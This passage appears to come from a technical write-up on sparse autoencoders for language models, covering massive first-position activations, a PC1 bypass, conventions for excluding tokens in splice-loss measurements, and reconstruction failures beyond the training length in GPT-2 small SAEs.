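They then recalculated PC1 without the first position. The last three columns of the table give the model's average loss, in nats, from an experiment in which they overwrote the PC1 part of every activation.

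| Model | PC1's share of variance | Share without the first position | Original loss | PC1 set to its overall mean | PC1 set to its mean at each position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first position. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B it doesn't, so a test that replaces only position 1 would miss many of the massive activations. Unusually large activations make up 1.4 per cent of tokens in GPT-2, 1.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9 per cent in Pythia-1.4B. Judging by the lengths of the validation sequences, first positions make up about 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of tokens in text of this kind, so almost none of the large activations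 in GPT-2 are at later positions, but a fair number in the other two models are.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B also depends on the BOS token. When the model ran without one, PC1 still accounted for 91 per cent of the variance after the first position was left out.

In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out the first column of the data lowered PC1's share only from 77 to 67 per cent, but leaving out all special tokens lowered it to 15 per cent. The shorter texts were probably padded at the start, so their BOS tokens weren't in the first column. Code for the splice test therefore has to find the first non-padding token of each text instead of using the first column.

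### What happens when PC1 is overwritten

Setting PC1 to its overall mean erases the massive activations, but it also disturbs ordinary tokens. Suppose that a text has 75 tokens and that the PC1 coefficient is 3,000 at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. The mean is 40. After the edit, position 1 has lost nearly all of its huge value, and each of the other 74 positions has gained 40. (The numbers are invented, but any edit of this kind has both effects.)

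The position mean changes the coefficient less. It replaces the coefficient at position 1 with the average at position 1 in other texts, so the huge value stays roughly the same. For GPT-2, this raised the loss by only 0.004 nats. Since the first token varies between texts in this setup, the result suggests that GPT-2's loss depends on the first position having a huge value but hardly on the exact amount. The same result for Llama-3.1-8B is less surprising because its first token is always BOS, so the position mean equals the original value.

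With the position mean, the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B still rose by almost 1.9 nats. Massive activations at full stops or other tokens would explain this, because they occur at different positions in different texts. An average at position 20, for example, would be too small for a text that has a massive activation there and too large for the others.

In GPT-2, most of the loss increase from the overall mean very likely comes from predictions after position 1. First-position predictions are about 1.5 per cent of the total, so their loss would have to rise by about 55 nats on average to raise the overall loss by 0.80. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats. The increase at later positions could come from the lost sink, the shift at ordinary tokens, or both.

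The choice of layer also matters. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of the feed-forward component in Llama-3.1-8B's second layer, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91 nats. Restoring the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer only reduced it to 10.82. By then, the attention heads between the two layers had already run without the massive activation. A splice at the middle layer doesn't affect those heads, so it only tests how the second half of the model depends on the sink.

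GPT-2 didn't follow this pattern. Removing PC1 from the output of its third feed-forward component lowered the loss slightly, to 3.91 nats, even though the 2025 analysis identified that component as the main source of the huge value. Perhaps later layers rebuild the value, but the published losses aren't enough to confirm this. Delisle and Tan also ran versions of this experiment that edited only first positions or only later ones. Those results would have helped here, but their tables don't include them.

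### An SAE that fails on the largest activations

Overwriting PC1 is much cruder than replacing activations with SAE reconstructions. In a more relevant test, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs without the largest activations, then spliced them in at every position, including those with the largest activations. For GPT-2, these SAEs were as good as standard ones on ordinary tokens, with an FVU outside PC1 of 0.134 against 0.136. Yet their average spliced loss was 5.32 nats, against 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

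The extra 1.21 nats can hardly come from errors at ordinary positions, since those errors were about the same size. It also can't all come from predictions made at the large activations, because if these are around 1.5 per cent of the total, each would have to get worse by more than 80 nats on average. Most plausibly, bad reconstructions at a few positions damaged predictions at many later ones, as we would expect from the attention-sink mechanism. The result was similar for Gemma-2-2B, where the spliced loss was 3.77 nats instead of 3.04, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tokens.

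This is good evidence that the first position *can* account for most of the loss increase, but much weaker evidence that it does so with a normally trained SAE, because these SAEs were trained without massive activations and reconstructed them very poorly. Standard SAEs reconstruct them far better. At GPT-2's large activations, which have a length above 752, the mean squared error outside PC1 was 247. That corresponds to an error of length 16, or at most about 2 per cent of the activation's length. The squared error at ordinary tokens was larger even in absolute terms, at 576.

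Given normalization, I would expect position 1 to carry little of GPT-2's splice cost of 0.081 nats.

The case is less clear for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the squared error was 21,004 at large activations and 1,167 at ordinary tokens. The error at large activations was still at most about 5 per cent of the activation's length.

Some first-position damage also affects only the prediction made at that position. Delisle and Tan ranked the directions of their GPT-2 SAEs by how much the loss rises when one direction is deleted from the reconstruction. Only 5.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred in another training run when the loss included every prediction, but 70 per cent did when it excluded the prediction at position 1. The exclusion had evidently brought different directions into the top 50, which suggests that deleting the original ones had mostly harmed the prediction at position 1. Deleting one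 of the original top 50 raised the average loss by 0.097 nats, which would amount to between 6 and 7 nats per first-position prediction if the whole increase fell there. The position test scores this local damage separately from any damage that reaches later tokens through attention, because an average over all targets would mix the two.

### Keeping PC1 outside the SAE

Delisle and Tan also tried to spare the SAE the work of reconstructing PC1. They call the method a bypass. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ be the mean activation and $c = \mathbf{v}_1^\top(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$ the PC1 coefficient of an activation $\mathbf{x}$. The reconstruction is then

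$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + c\,\mathbf{v}_1 + \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}-c\,\mathbf{v}_1)$$

The SAE trains only on what remains after the PC1 component is subtracted. During the splice, the original PC1 component is added back unchanged, so the language model keeps the signal that its sinks depend on.

A standard SAE uses a surprising amount of its capacity on PC1. It can use 64 directions per token, and at the large activations of GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of them were at least slightly aligned with PC1 (using a squared cosine threshold of 0.01). Each of these directions also has a part that points away from PC1, and these unwanted parts have to cancel. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their squared lengths added up to 457 times the squared length of their sum. When the parts cancel this much, a modest mistake in one weight can leave a large error.

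The bypass lowered the splice cost in every model they tested, though usually not by much.

| Model | Splice cost, standard SAE (nats) | Splice cost, bypass (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 44% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3% |

Each figure comes from one SAE and 256 text sequences. A second comparison used three SAEs per method and 64 sequences. The bypass again lowered the loss for Qwen-2.5-7B (by 0.043 nats) and Pythia-1.4B (by 0.011 nats). For GPT-2 the difference was less than 0.0001 nats, so the 8 per cent reduction in the table may be due to chance in one training run.

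The bypass also has a small advantage because it passes on the PC1 coefficient in addition to the 64 SAE weights. With the SAE limited to 63 weights to make the totals equal, Qwen-2.5-7B kept nearly all of its improvement, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than with the standard SAE.

The reduction in the loss added by splicing cannot be attributed to massive activations alone, because the bypass preserves PC1 at every position and frees SAE directions at ordinary tokens as well as those with large activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 27 of the 64 directions that a standard SAE uses are aligned with PC1, even at ordinary tokens. The bypass reduced the squared error outside PC1 at both kinds of token, with large activations accounting for 67 per cent of the total reduction in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 16 per cent in GPT-2.

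Better reconstruction of the activation outside PC1 is a more likely reason for the bypass's improvement than exact preservation of PC1. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that no direction dominates. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the whitened SAEs had 2.4 times the total error of the standard ones, and about three quarters of that error lay along PC1, judging by the published figures. The spliced loss with the whitened SAEs was still only 2.465 nats, almost the same as the 2.462 with the bypass and clearly below the 2.505 with the standard SAEs. Both the whitened SAEs and the bypass reconstructed the rest of the activation much better than the standard SAEs did.

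None of their tables divides the loss increase from splicing by source or target position, so the 0.05 nats that Qwen-2.5-7B gains could come from tokens with massive activations or from ordinary tokens. Two mixed splices would help separate these. The first uses the bypass reconstruction at massive activations and the standard one at ordinary tokens, and the second does the opposite. If the first gains most of the 0.05 nats on ordinary predictions and the second gains little, errors at the massive activations were the main problem. If the second gains most of it, the main problem was the standard SAE's errors at ordinary tokens.

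## Deciding which tokens to leave out and what each choice changes

Many researchers deal with massive activations more simply by dropping the first token. This can mean leaving the first position out of the SAE's training data, keeping its original activation during the splice, or leaving its prediction out of the average loss. Of these, only keeping the original activation stops an error at the first position from harming later predictions.

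### Training, splicing and scoring

Training exclusion means that the SAE learns only from activations at other positions, but it doesn't change the splice. If the researcher then replaces every activation, the SAE has to reconstruct a vector unlike anything in its training data, and later layers receive the result. Training exclusion alone can therefore considerably increase the loss that splicing adds. In an extreme case, the GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained without the largest activations had a spliced loss 1.21 nats above the standard one. The same treatment raised the spliced loss from 3.20 to 3.50 nats for Pythia-1.4B and from 2.50 to 2.87 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

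Splice exclusion means that position 1 keeps its original activation while SAE reconstructions replace the others. Position 1 then has no error to spread, and the loss on the first prediction is unchanged.

Excluding position 1 from scoring removes one loss value from the average but doesn't change the spliced run, so any error there still makes later predictions worse.

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. A sequence of 128 tokens gives 127 predictions. Suppose the error at position 1 raises the loss by 5 nats on the first prediction and by 0.02 nats on each of the other 126. Errors at the other positions add 0.08 nats to each of those 126. For simplicity, assume the effects add up.

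| Activation at position 1 | First prediction | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced | Scored | 0.139 |
| Replaced | Left out | 0.100 |
| Original kept | Scored | 0.079 |
| Original kept | Left out | 0.080 |

A researcher could describe any of the last three rows as "excluding the first token". The difference between 0.100 and 0.080 is the amount by which the error at position 1 raises the loss on later predictions, and leaving the first prediction out of the average doesn't remove it. Keeping the original activation at position 1 removes it, but also makes the loss increase on the first prediction zero. Including that zero pulls the average slightly below the average for the other 126 predictions, so it makes sense to leave out the first prediction as well.

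The 5-nat rise on one prediction adds 5/127, or 0.039 nats, to the mean, which is almost half of the 0.081 nats that Delisle and Tan measured for GPT-2. The same rise would add 0.079 nats with the 64-token contexts of Gao and colleagues, but only 0.005 nats with the 1,024-token sequences on which Lieberum and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope. Two researchers could therefore measure quite different mean loss increases from splicing in the same SAE just because one used shorter texts. Delisle and Tan's 256 GPT-2 sequences averaged only 69 predictions each, so each nat of extra loss at the first prediction would raise their mean by 0.015 nats.

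Scoring exclusion is also easy to get wrong in code, because each loss involves two tokens, the current one and the next one. A mask on the current token removes the prediction made at the BOS token, as intended. If the mask is shifted by one place, it applies to the next token and keeps that prediction, because BOS is never the next token in a single text. It may instead remove the prediction of the end-of-sequence token.

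### What researchers do in practice

Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both the training activations and the averaged results in Gemma Scope. In describing the metric, they don't say whether the SAE replaced the BOS activation during the splice. If it did, all later predictions depended on the reconstruction of a vector the SAE had never trained on. If the original stayed in place, the published result covers only the kinds of tokens the SAE was trained on. Delisle and Tan report that Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2, two later SAE collections, also exclude start, end and padding tokens.

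The 2024 analysis that tested GPT-2 small on Lambada also measured loss increases on ordinary text. The analysts replaced a whole layer's activations with reconstructions, then excluded the first and last positions from their results. They considered it necessary to exclude BOS because its activation is much larger than later ones. Excluding BOS keeps it from dominating an average reconstruction error. But if the SAE replaced the BOS activation, the loss increases at later positions still include any harm caused by that replacement.

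In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, the Qwen Team filtered the training data by activation norm instead of by token. They removed activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable, but didn't give a cutoff. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token.

Delisle and Tan tested how much the missing cutoff matters by applying limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm to activations from Qwen3-8B. At layers 7 and 18, all three limits removed the same 0.8 per cent of activations. First positions make up 0.78 per cent of the tokens in full 128-token sequences, so the filter probably removed little else. At layer 30, limits of 5 and 10 again removed 0.8 per cent, but a limit of 20 removed almost nothing, so the outliers there must have norms between 10 and 20 times the median.

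The released SAEs reconstruct the outliers very badly at layer 7 and very well at layer 30, which suggests that the filter removed these outliers from the training data at layer 7 but not at layer 30. If the Qwen Team used the same multiple of the median as the cutoff at every layer, that multiple was probably above 10. Two SAEs from the same release can therefore differ in whether they trained on the first position.

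Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation vector's own entries and then rescale the vector to length one, so they need no cutoff. They also calculate reconstruction errors on the rescaled vectors. Delisle and Tan include the first position at every stage for their standard SAEs. They leave only padding out of the training data and average the loss over every prediction that has a next token.

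| Work | What the researchers leave out or change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens | SAE training and scoring |
| GPT-2 small analysis, 2024 | First and last positions | Scoring |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Activations with extremely large norms, cutoff not given | SAE training |
| Gao and colleagues | Length of every activation, rescaled to one | SAE training and reconstruction error |
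| Delisle and Tan, standard SAEs | Padding tokens | SAE training and scoring |
| Delisle and Tan, norm-filtered SAEs | Activations more than ten times the median norm | SAE training |

The table has no example of splice exclusion. The closest is the bypass, which keeps the PC1 component of every activation and replaces the rest.

Software settings can also leave these choices unclear. One open-source library for training SAEs has a setting for adding a BOS token to each text and another for normalizing activations. A researcher who knows both settings still doesn't know whether the SAE was trained on the BOS activation, whether the splice replaced that activation with its reconstruction, or whether the loss included the prediction made at that position.

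### Why the same rule fails on another model

A rule that drops the first position removes the massive activations only if they are there. Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with and without an added BOS token, and their results show how easily this rule fails. The table gives PC1's share of the variance for texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | BOS token | All tokens | Without the first column | Also without special tokens |
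|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Added | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not added | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Added | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Not added | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None by default | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The rule hardly works for Qwen-2.5-7B, and it works for Llama-3.1-8B only with a BOS token. Without BOS, Llama seems to produce massive activations at other tokens. Gemma-2-2B has no dominant direction without BOS, so an exclusion rule has little to remove.

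The token counts for Gemma-2-2B support the explanation that padding moved many BOS tokens out of the first column. Turning BOS off reduced the total across 128 texts by only 78 tokens, so 50 texts were evidently long enough to fill the window either way. Only those 50 would have had BOS in the first column, and dropping that column would have left 78 BOS tokens in the data. When Delisle and Tan allowed up to 512 tokens, no text filled the window, and dropping the first column left PC1's share unchanged at 71 per cent.

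A mask on special tokens solves this problem for Gemma but creates another for models like GPT-2. Delisle and Tan ran GPT-2 without a BOS token, so its first position held ordinary text. The mask would have removed nothing there, leaving the massive activations in. The 2024 analysis used the same model but put BOS before the text, so the mask would have worked.

Adding a BOS token where the tokenizer doesn't supply one also helps because the excluded position then holds no text. In one experiment, researchers compared ways of getting a typical activation for a single token. Running the token alone worked worst because that put it in the first position. Putting another token before it, even a randomly chosen one, helped considerably in every model tested. But adding a token isn't enough for a model like Qwen-2.5-7B if its massive activations also occur later in the text.

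A norm filter can find massive activations wherever they occur, so it is the better choice for such models. The cutoff has to be relative to the model's other activations. Delisle and Tan's cutoffs for a large norm ranged from 526 in Pythia-1.4B to 2,848 in Qwen-2.5-7B, so a fixed cutoff from one model would not work for another. Researchers should also report whether they measured the norm from zero or from the mean activation. Delisle and Tan measured it from zero when they tested the Qwen-Scope cutoff and from the mean when they filtered the training data for their own SAEs.

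Filtering doesn't necessarily improve the SAE on the tokens that remain. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, the filtered SAEs reconstructed ordinary tokens about as well as the standard ones. In Qwen-2.5-7B they did clearly worse, leaving 34 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 28 per cent for the standard SAEs. It isn't clear why, since standard SAEs for this model use so many of their directions on PC1 that one might have expected filtering to help.

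### How one position can change a feature ranking

Leaving out tokens can matter even more for results derived from the loss, such as Delisle and Tan's ranking of GPT-2 SAE directions by the damage from deleting them. They compared the top 50 directions of ten SAEs trained on the same data in the same order but from different random initializations. They counted a direction as matched if another SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

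| SAEs | Predictions used for the ranking | Matched, ranked by loss | Matched, ranked by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Standard | All except the first | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Trained without position 1 | All | 40.4% | 35.0% |
| PC1 bypass | All | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| PC1 bypass | All except the first | 65.7% | 77.1% |

The share of the top 50 directions with a match rose from 5.5 to 70 per cent without any retraining. About 40 per cent of all directions in these dictionaries have a match, so a random selection would have had far more matches than the original top 50 and far fewer than the new one. A small share of the predictions had originally determined which directions looked most important.

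Excluding the first position from SAE training instead raised the match rate only to about 40 per cent, roughly that of a random selection. The ranking still included the first prediction. Because these SAEs had never learned to reconstruct the activation behind it, they may have used more or less arbitrary directions there, with a large effect on the loss.

With the bypass, leaving out the first prediction made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem came from how standard SAEs reconstruct PC1 and not from anything else about the first position. Researchers can therefore fix the ranking without dropping any tokens. When Delisle and Tan instead removed the directions partly aligned with PC1 from the ranking of their standard GPT-2 SAEs, 77.5 per cent of the remaining top 50 had a match.

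The original top 50 did matter for the loss, mostly because deleting one of them badly damaged the first prediction, so a higher match rate doesn't prove that the new ranking is right and the old one wrong. Researchers should leave that prediction out to learn which directions matter for ordinary text, and keep it in to learn which ones a spliced model needs.

### For and against leaving the first position out

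The best argument for excluding the BOS token is that it carries no information about the particular text, so an SAE direction that is active only at BOS doesn't describe anything in the text. Reconstructing the BOS activation is also unnecessary, because a researcher could store the original vector once and put it back in every spliced run. Restoring it wouldn't give the later layers any information about the text that the SAE had missed.

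That argument doesn't hold when the first position contains a real word. In the earlier example, "Rome lies in sunny", keeping the original activation at "Rome" would restore the prediction of "Italy" and hide the SAE's error. The loss increase from splicing would then partly reflect information that never went through the SAE. A norm filter has the same drawback at full stops and other ordinary tokens with massive activations, and the share of such tokens varies by model.

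The main argument against excluding the first position is that the language model uses it as an attention sink, whether or not it has any content. If an SAE can't reconstruct the activations there, the model can't run properly on that SAE's reconstructions alone.

How much this matters depends on what the SAE is for. To compare benchmarks, the Qwen Team looked only at the directions active at the last token of each question. To steer a model, they added a multiple of one direction to the original activation. Neither use puts a reconstruction into the model, so an SAE that fails at the first position can still work well for both. But it would be misleading to leave out the first position when measuring how much that SAE's reconstructions raise the loss, then cite the result as evidence that they can replace the model's activations.

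It is therefore best to report two increases in loss. The first, with every activation replaced and every prediction scored, measures the effect of using the SAE everywhere. The second, with the original activations kept at the excluded positions and the predictions there left unscored, measures how well the SAE handles the rest of the text. If the two differ greatly, a third run that replaces every activation but still leaves those predictions unscored shows how much of the difference comes from them and how much from harm to other predictions.

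Readers also need the sequence length, the exclusion rule, the share of tokens it removes and whether the SAE trained on those tokens. Using the invented numbers above, a complete statement could be: "The splice raises the loss by 0.139 nats when all activations are replaced, and by 0.080 nats when the original BOS activation is kept and its prediction is left out. Sequences have 128 tokens, BOS makes up 0.8 per cent of tokens, and the SAE did not train on BOS."

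## Measuring the increase by position and beyond the training length

An SAE can reconstruct activations well in the first 128 tokens of a text and badly after that. The average loss increase from splicing in its reconstructions then depends on the length of the evaluation texts. Suppose the splice raises the loss by 0.08 nats on each prediction up to token 128 and by 2.0 nats on each later one. (The numbers are invented, but SAEs for GPT-2 small failed in much the same way in 2024.)

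| Length of each text in tokens | Average loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.08 |
| 256 | 1.04 |
| 512 | 1.52 |
| 1,024 | 1.76 |

The last value, 1.76, is the weighted average (128 × 0.08 + 896 × 2.0) / 1,024. A researcher who tested only 128-token texts would report a loss increase of 0.08 and miss the failure at later positions. Testing only 1,024-token texts would give 1.76, which might lead the researcher to discard an SAE that works well on short texts.

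When the texts differ in length, the averaging method also affects the result. With 90 texts of 128 tokens and 10 texts of 1,024, the average over all predictions is 0.87 nats. Averaging within each text and then across texts gives 0.25 nats. The results differ because the long texts contain almost half of the tokens but make up only a tenth of the texts.

In this example, 128 is the SAE's training length, the number of tokens in the longest sequence used to produce its training activations. The training length can be much shorter than the longest text the language model accepts, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 small. An SAE with a training length of 128 was not trained on any activations from position 129 or later.

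### Plotting the increase against position

The rows that a researcher saves for each prediction already include the position, so a position curve needs little extra work.

1. Find the training length. SAE configuration files often list it as the context size.
2. Choose documents several times longer than the training length, and cut them all to the same length.
3. Besides the two losses at each position, save the squared reconstruction error there and the number of active SAE directions.
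4. Average each quantity by position. Use single positions at the start of the text and around the training length, and groups of 32 or 64 positions elsewhere to reduce noise.
5. Plot the original loss, the loss increase, the reconstruction error and the number of active directions on the same horizontal axis.
6. Report two averages of the loss increase, one up to the training length and one beyond it.

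The reconstruction error and the number of active directions are measured at source positions, while the loss increase is measured at target positions, so their curves by position can have different shapes.

The FVU should be calculated with the same variance at every position. Otherwise, a position with unusually varied activations would look easy to reconstruct just because its error is divided by a larger number. The number of active directions is useful only if the SAE can change it. A ReLU or JumpReLU SAE may use more directions for unfamiliar activations, but a TopK SAE uses $k$ directions at every position, so the count stays the same even when the reconstruction fails.

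### Other reasons why the curve may rise

A language model usually predicts better later in a text because it has more context. This can make the loss increase grow with position even if the SAE reconstructs every activation equally well. Suppose the model gives a name a probability of 0.10 near the start of an article and 0.50 near the end, after the article has mentioned it several times. If the splice removes all the information the model took from the context, both probabilities might fall to 0.08. The loss then rises by 0.22 nats at the early position and 1.83 at the late one. The late prediction really is damaged more, but this doesn't show that the SAE reconstructs late activations worse. Comparing only predictions with similar original losses would reduce this problem.

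Late positions also come only from long documents. If the evaluation set mixes news items with books and legal contracts, nearly all the predictions past position 1,000 come from the books and contracts. An SAE might do worse on contracts at any position. Using only long documents, all cut to the same length, solves this, but the results then apply only to long documents.

A stricter control is to score the same tokens twice, for example the last 64 tokens of a 1,024-token passage, once with the other 960 tokens before them and once with only the preceding 64. The target tokens are identical, so a difference in the loss increase must come from the position or the amount of context. The original loss will usually differ between the two runs too, so the results should include it for both.

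Errors can also accumulate across positions. At position 900, an attention head after the splice can read from 900 reconstructed activations, and each may add a little error. This accumulation does not affect the reconstruction error when the researcher uses one SAE at a time, because the SAE then receives the original activation at every position. If the reconstruction error then jumps just after the training length, the SAE itself is reconstructing those activations poorly.

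This no longer holds with SAEs at several layers. In the 2024 analysis of GPT-2 small on Lambada, replacing the activations at an early layer usually made the later SAEs reconstruct worse, even within the first 100 tokens.

Two partial splices can help find the source of damage at late positions. One replaces only the activations beyond the training length, and the other replaces only the earlier ones. The loss is measured on the same late predictions in both cases. As with the test of the first position, the two loss increases need not add up to the increase from the full splice.

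### Curves for Gemma 2 and GPT-2

Lieberum and colleagues plotted reconstruction error by position for SAEs with 131,000 directions at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. They used 1,024-token sequences of the same kind of text as in training. The error was close to zero at the start and rose quickly over the first few tokens. After that, the curve depended on the site:

- For attention outputs, the error kept rising but was nearly flat after 100 tokens.
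- For MLP outputs, it peaked at about the tenth token and then fell slightly.
- For the residual stream, it kept rising and levelled off more gradually.

They suggest this happens because attention mostly tracks connections across long stretches of text, so its outputs become more complex as the context grows, while much of what MLP layers do, such as recognizing short sequences of words, needs little context. The curves for other models, layers and SAE sizes looked similar.

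The loss increase seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens, particularly for the residual stream, but Lieberum and colleagues found the measurements too noisy to be sure.

A rough calculation shows why. Their 2,048 sequences supply at most 2,048 predictions per position. In the earlier invented example, where 1 per cent of predictions got worse by 5 nats, the loss increase has a standard deviation of about 0.5 nats. The standard error at one position would then be 0.011 nats, so two positions could easily differ by 0.03 nats by chance, which is more than a third of the example's average increase.

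Smaller evaluation sets make even the average over all positions uncertain. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a post on a personal blog, used 200 sequences of 256 tokens and resampled whole sequences for its intervals. In a 410-million-parameter model, the splice raised the loss by 76.5 per cent (95 per cent interval: 62 to 95 per cent). A loss curve by position from the same data would have only about 200 predictions at each position.

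Gao and colleagues also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, although their sequences had only 64 tokens. They suspect that the residual stream contains more features at later positions. This would be a particular problem for their TopK SAEs, which can't use more directions to represent the extra features.

The activity of some of those directions varies with position. In all the SAEs that Gao and colleagues examined for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the two most frequently active directions showed the same two patterns. One became more active towards the end of the context and was active on about 40 per cent of tokens. The other became more active towards the beginning, excluding the first position, and was active on about 35 per cent.

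The Gemma Scope curves show low error at the start of a text, but they leave out BOS, so their first few tokens are the ones after it. They therefore don't contradict the evidence that reconstructing the first position can raise the loss substantially. Gao and colleagues included that position and found it very easy to reconstruct relative to its size, yet splicing in the reconstruction damaged the prediction there more than elsewhere.

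In a plot of loss by target position, any harm that an error at position 1 does to later predictions would appear along the whole curve rather than as a peak at the start. A flat curve therefore doesn't rule out a harmful error at position 1.

### How SAEs for GPT-2 small failed after 128 tokens

According to Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every residual stream layer of GPT-2 small in February 2024. Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* lists a context size of 128 tokens. Bloom reported that the model's loss was about 3.3 nats originally and between 3.32 and 3.57 with an SAE's reconstruction spliced in, depending on the layer.

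Another researcher tried to reproduce the results for two layers and got much higher losses. The first attempt may have used different text, so the researcher repeated it on OpenWebText, the collection of web pages Bloom had used to train the SAEs.

| Layer | Spliced loss, Bloom | Spliced loss, first replication | Spliced loss, replication on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
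| 7 | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |

At layer 1, Bloom's figure implies a loss increase of 0.03 nats, while the second replication implies 3.15 nats. The larger increase divides the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 23.

The two researchers first looked for a bug. They considered padding tokens in the average, an evaluation batch that was too small, and activations from the wrong site. The replicating researcher checked that two software libraries gave the same activations. Bloom sampled text from the model with an SAE in place, and the text seemed about as good as before. For a while, a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder bias seemed to be the cause, but correcting for it helped with only some of the SAEs.

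A third researcher then noticed that the SAEs got much worse after position 128. Bloom's evaluation code had limited texts to 128 tokens, while the replication had used texts of any length. The replicating researcher got Bloom's results after cutting the texts to 128 tokens, so both sets of numbers had been correct for the lengths they covered.

A follow-up to the Lambada tests used 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText in sequences of 1,024. That gives about 98 sequences, which is enough to detect a change this large but would be far too few to detect a difference of a few hundredths of a nat at a single position.

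The reconstruction error and the number of active directions followed reasonable trends up to position 128. Beyond that position, both rose sharply, and so did the increase in loss. It isn't clear why the earlier replication found almost the same average number of active directions as Bloom (59 against 57 at layer 7).

At late positions, the loss rose much more for layers 1 to 4 than for later layers. The rise didn't always start exactly at the training length. In the last layers the loss stayed low until about position 200, while the layer 0 SAE worked well only up to about 128. The analysts missed this at first because they looked only at positions that were powers of two, and by 256, the next one after 128, the results were terrible at every layer.

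The first published version of the loss curve appeared to show that the model predicted better with reconstructions than with its own activations. After a reader asked about this, the analysts found a bug in the plotting script.

Activations at late positions had very slightly smaller norms than those at early ones, so activation size doesn't explain the higher error. A sudden change in the text doesn't explain it either, because there is no reason to expect randomly chosen web text to become harder at the same position in every sequence.

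The same analysts also tested GPT-2 small on the Children's Book Test, in which a model reads 20 sentences from a book and fills in a missing word in the next one. The model got 41.9 per cent of 1,000 questions right without a splice. Splicing in reconstructions at an early layer left it with almost no right answers, while at later layers it kept about two thirds of its accuracy. On Lambada, which has shorter passages, splicing had done little harm at early layers and more at late ones. This suggests that early-layer SAEs work well on short texts and fail on long ones, although children's books also differ from the SAEs' training text in vocabulary and style.

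### Position vectors and other explanations

GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{e}_{\text{token}} + \mathbf{p}_t$$

The layer 0 SAE receives exactly this sum. During training it received only sums that included $\mathbf{p}_1$ to $\mathbf{p}_{128}$, so at position 500 it has to reconstruct a vector that includes the unfamiliar $\mathbf{p}_{500}$. One of the analysts thought this explained most of the error at layer 0, since the activation there contains only the token and position vectors.

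The same analyst was less convinced about later layers. Activations at layer 0 are about a tenth as large as at any later layer, so the original position vector is only a small part of what the later SAEs receive. But the model could strengthen positional information across layers or combine it with other information. Gao and colleagues found two position-tracking directions at layer 8, which shows that positional information is still prominent there. Those directions come from different SAEs, though, and could behave differently on longer texts.

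Pythia, a family of models that came up in the same discussion, uses rotary position embeddings. Instead of adding a vector, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

$$(R_m\mathbf{q})^\top(R_n\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{n-m}\,\mathbf{k}$$

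The attention score depends on the distance $n-m$ between the two tokens, and the residual stream contains no vector that belongs to position 500 alone. Positional information can still get into the stream. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$. But this weight changes only gradually after position 128, whereas GPT-2's learned position vectors can differ arbitrarily from one position to the next.

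The researcher who had tried to reproduce Bloom's results made the same plot for an SAE at layer 1 of Pythia-70m, also with a training length of 128. The loss increase didn't jump after position 128. This supports the explanation based on position vectors, but the result comes from a single SAE on a model with 70 million parameters. The training texts also varied in length up to 128 tokens, and the shorter ones were padded at the start, while Bloom's had almost no padding.

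It is unclear how varying the length would help by itself, because the SAE still never received activations from beyond position 128. It might have learned to rely less on absolute position, but nobody in the discussion tested this. One test would be to train SAEs for both GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, each with fixed and with varying lengths, and plot the four curves. If only the two GPT-2 SAEs fail, the position embeddings are the likely cause. Another participant thought that either rotary embeddings or longer training sequences would have been enough to avoid the failure.

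There is also a more direct test for GPT-2. Before running the SAE at position $t$, the researcher replaces the position vector with one from some position $s$ within the training length, and reverses the change afterwards:

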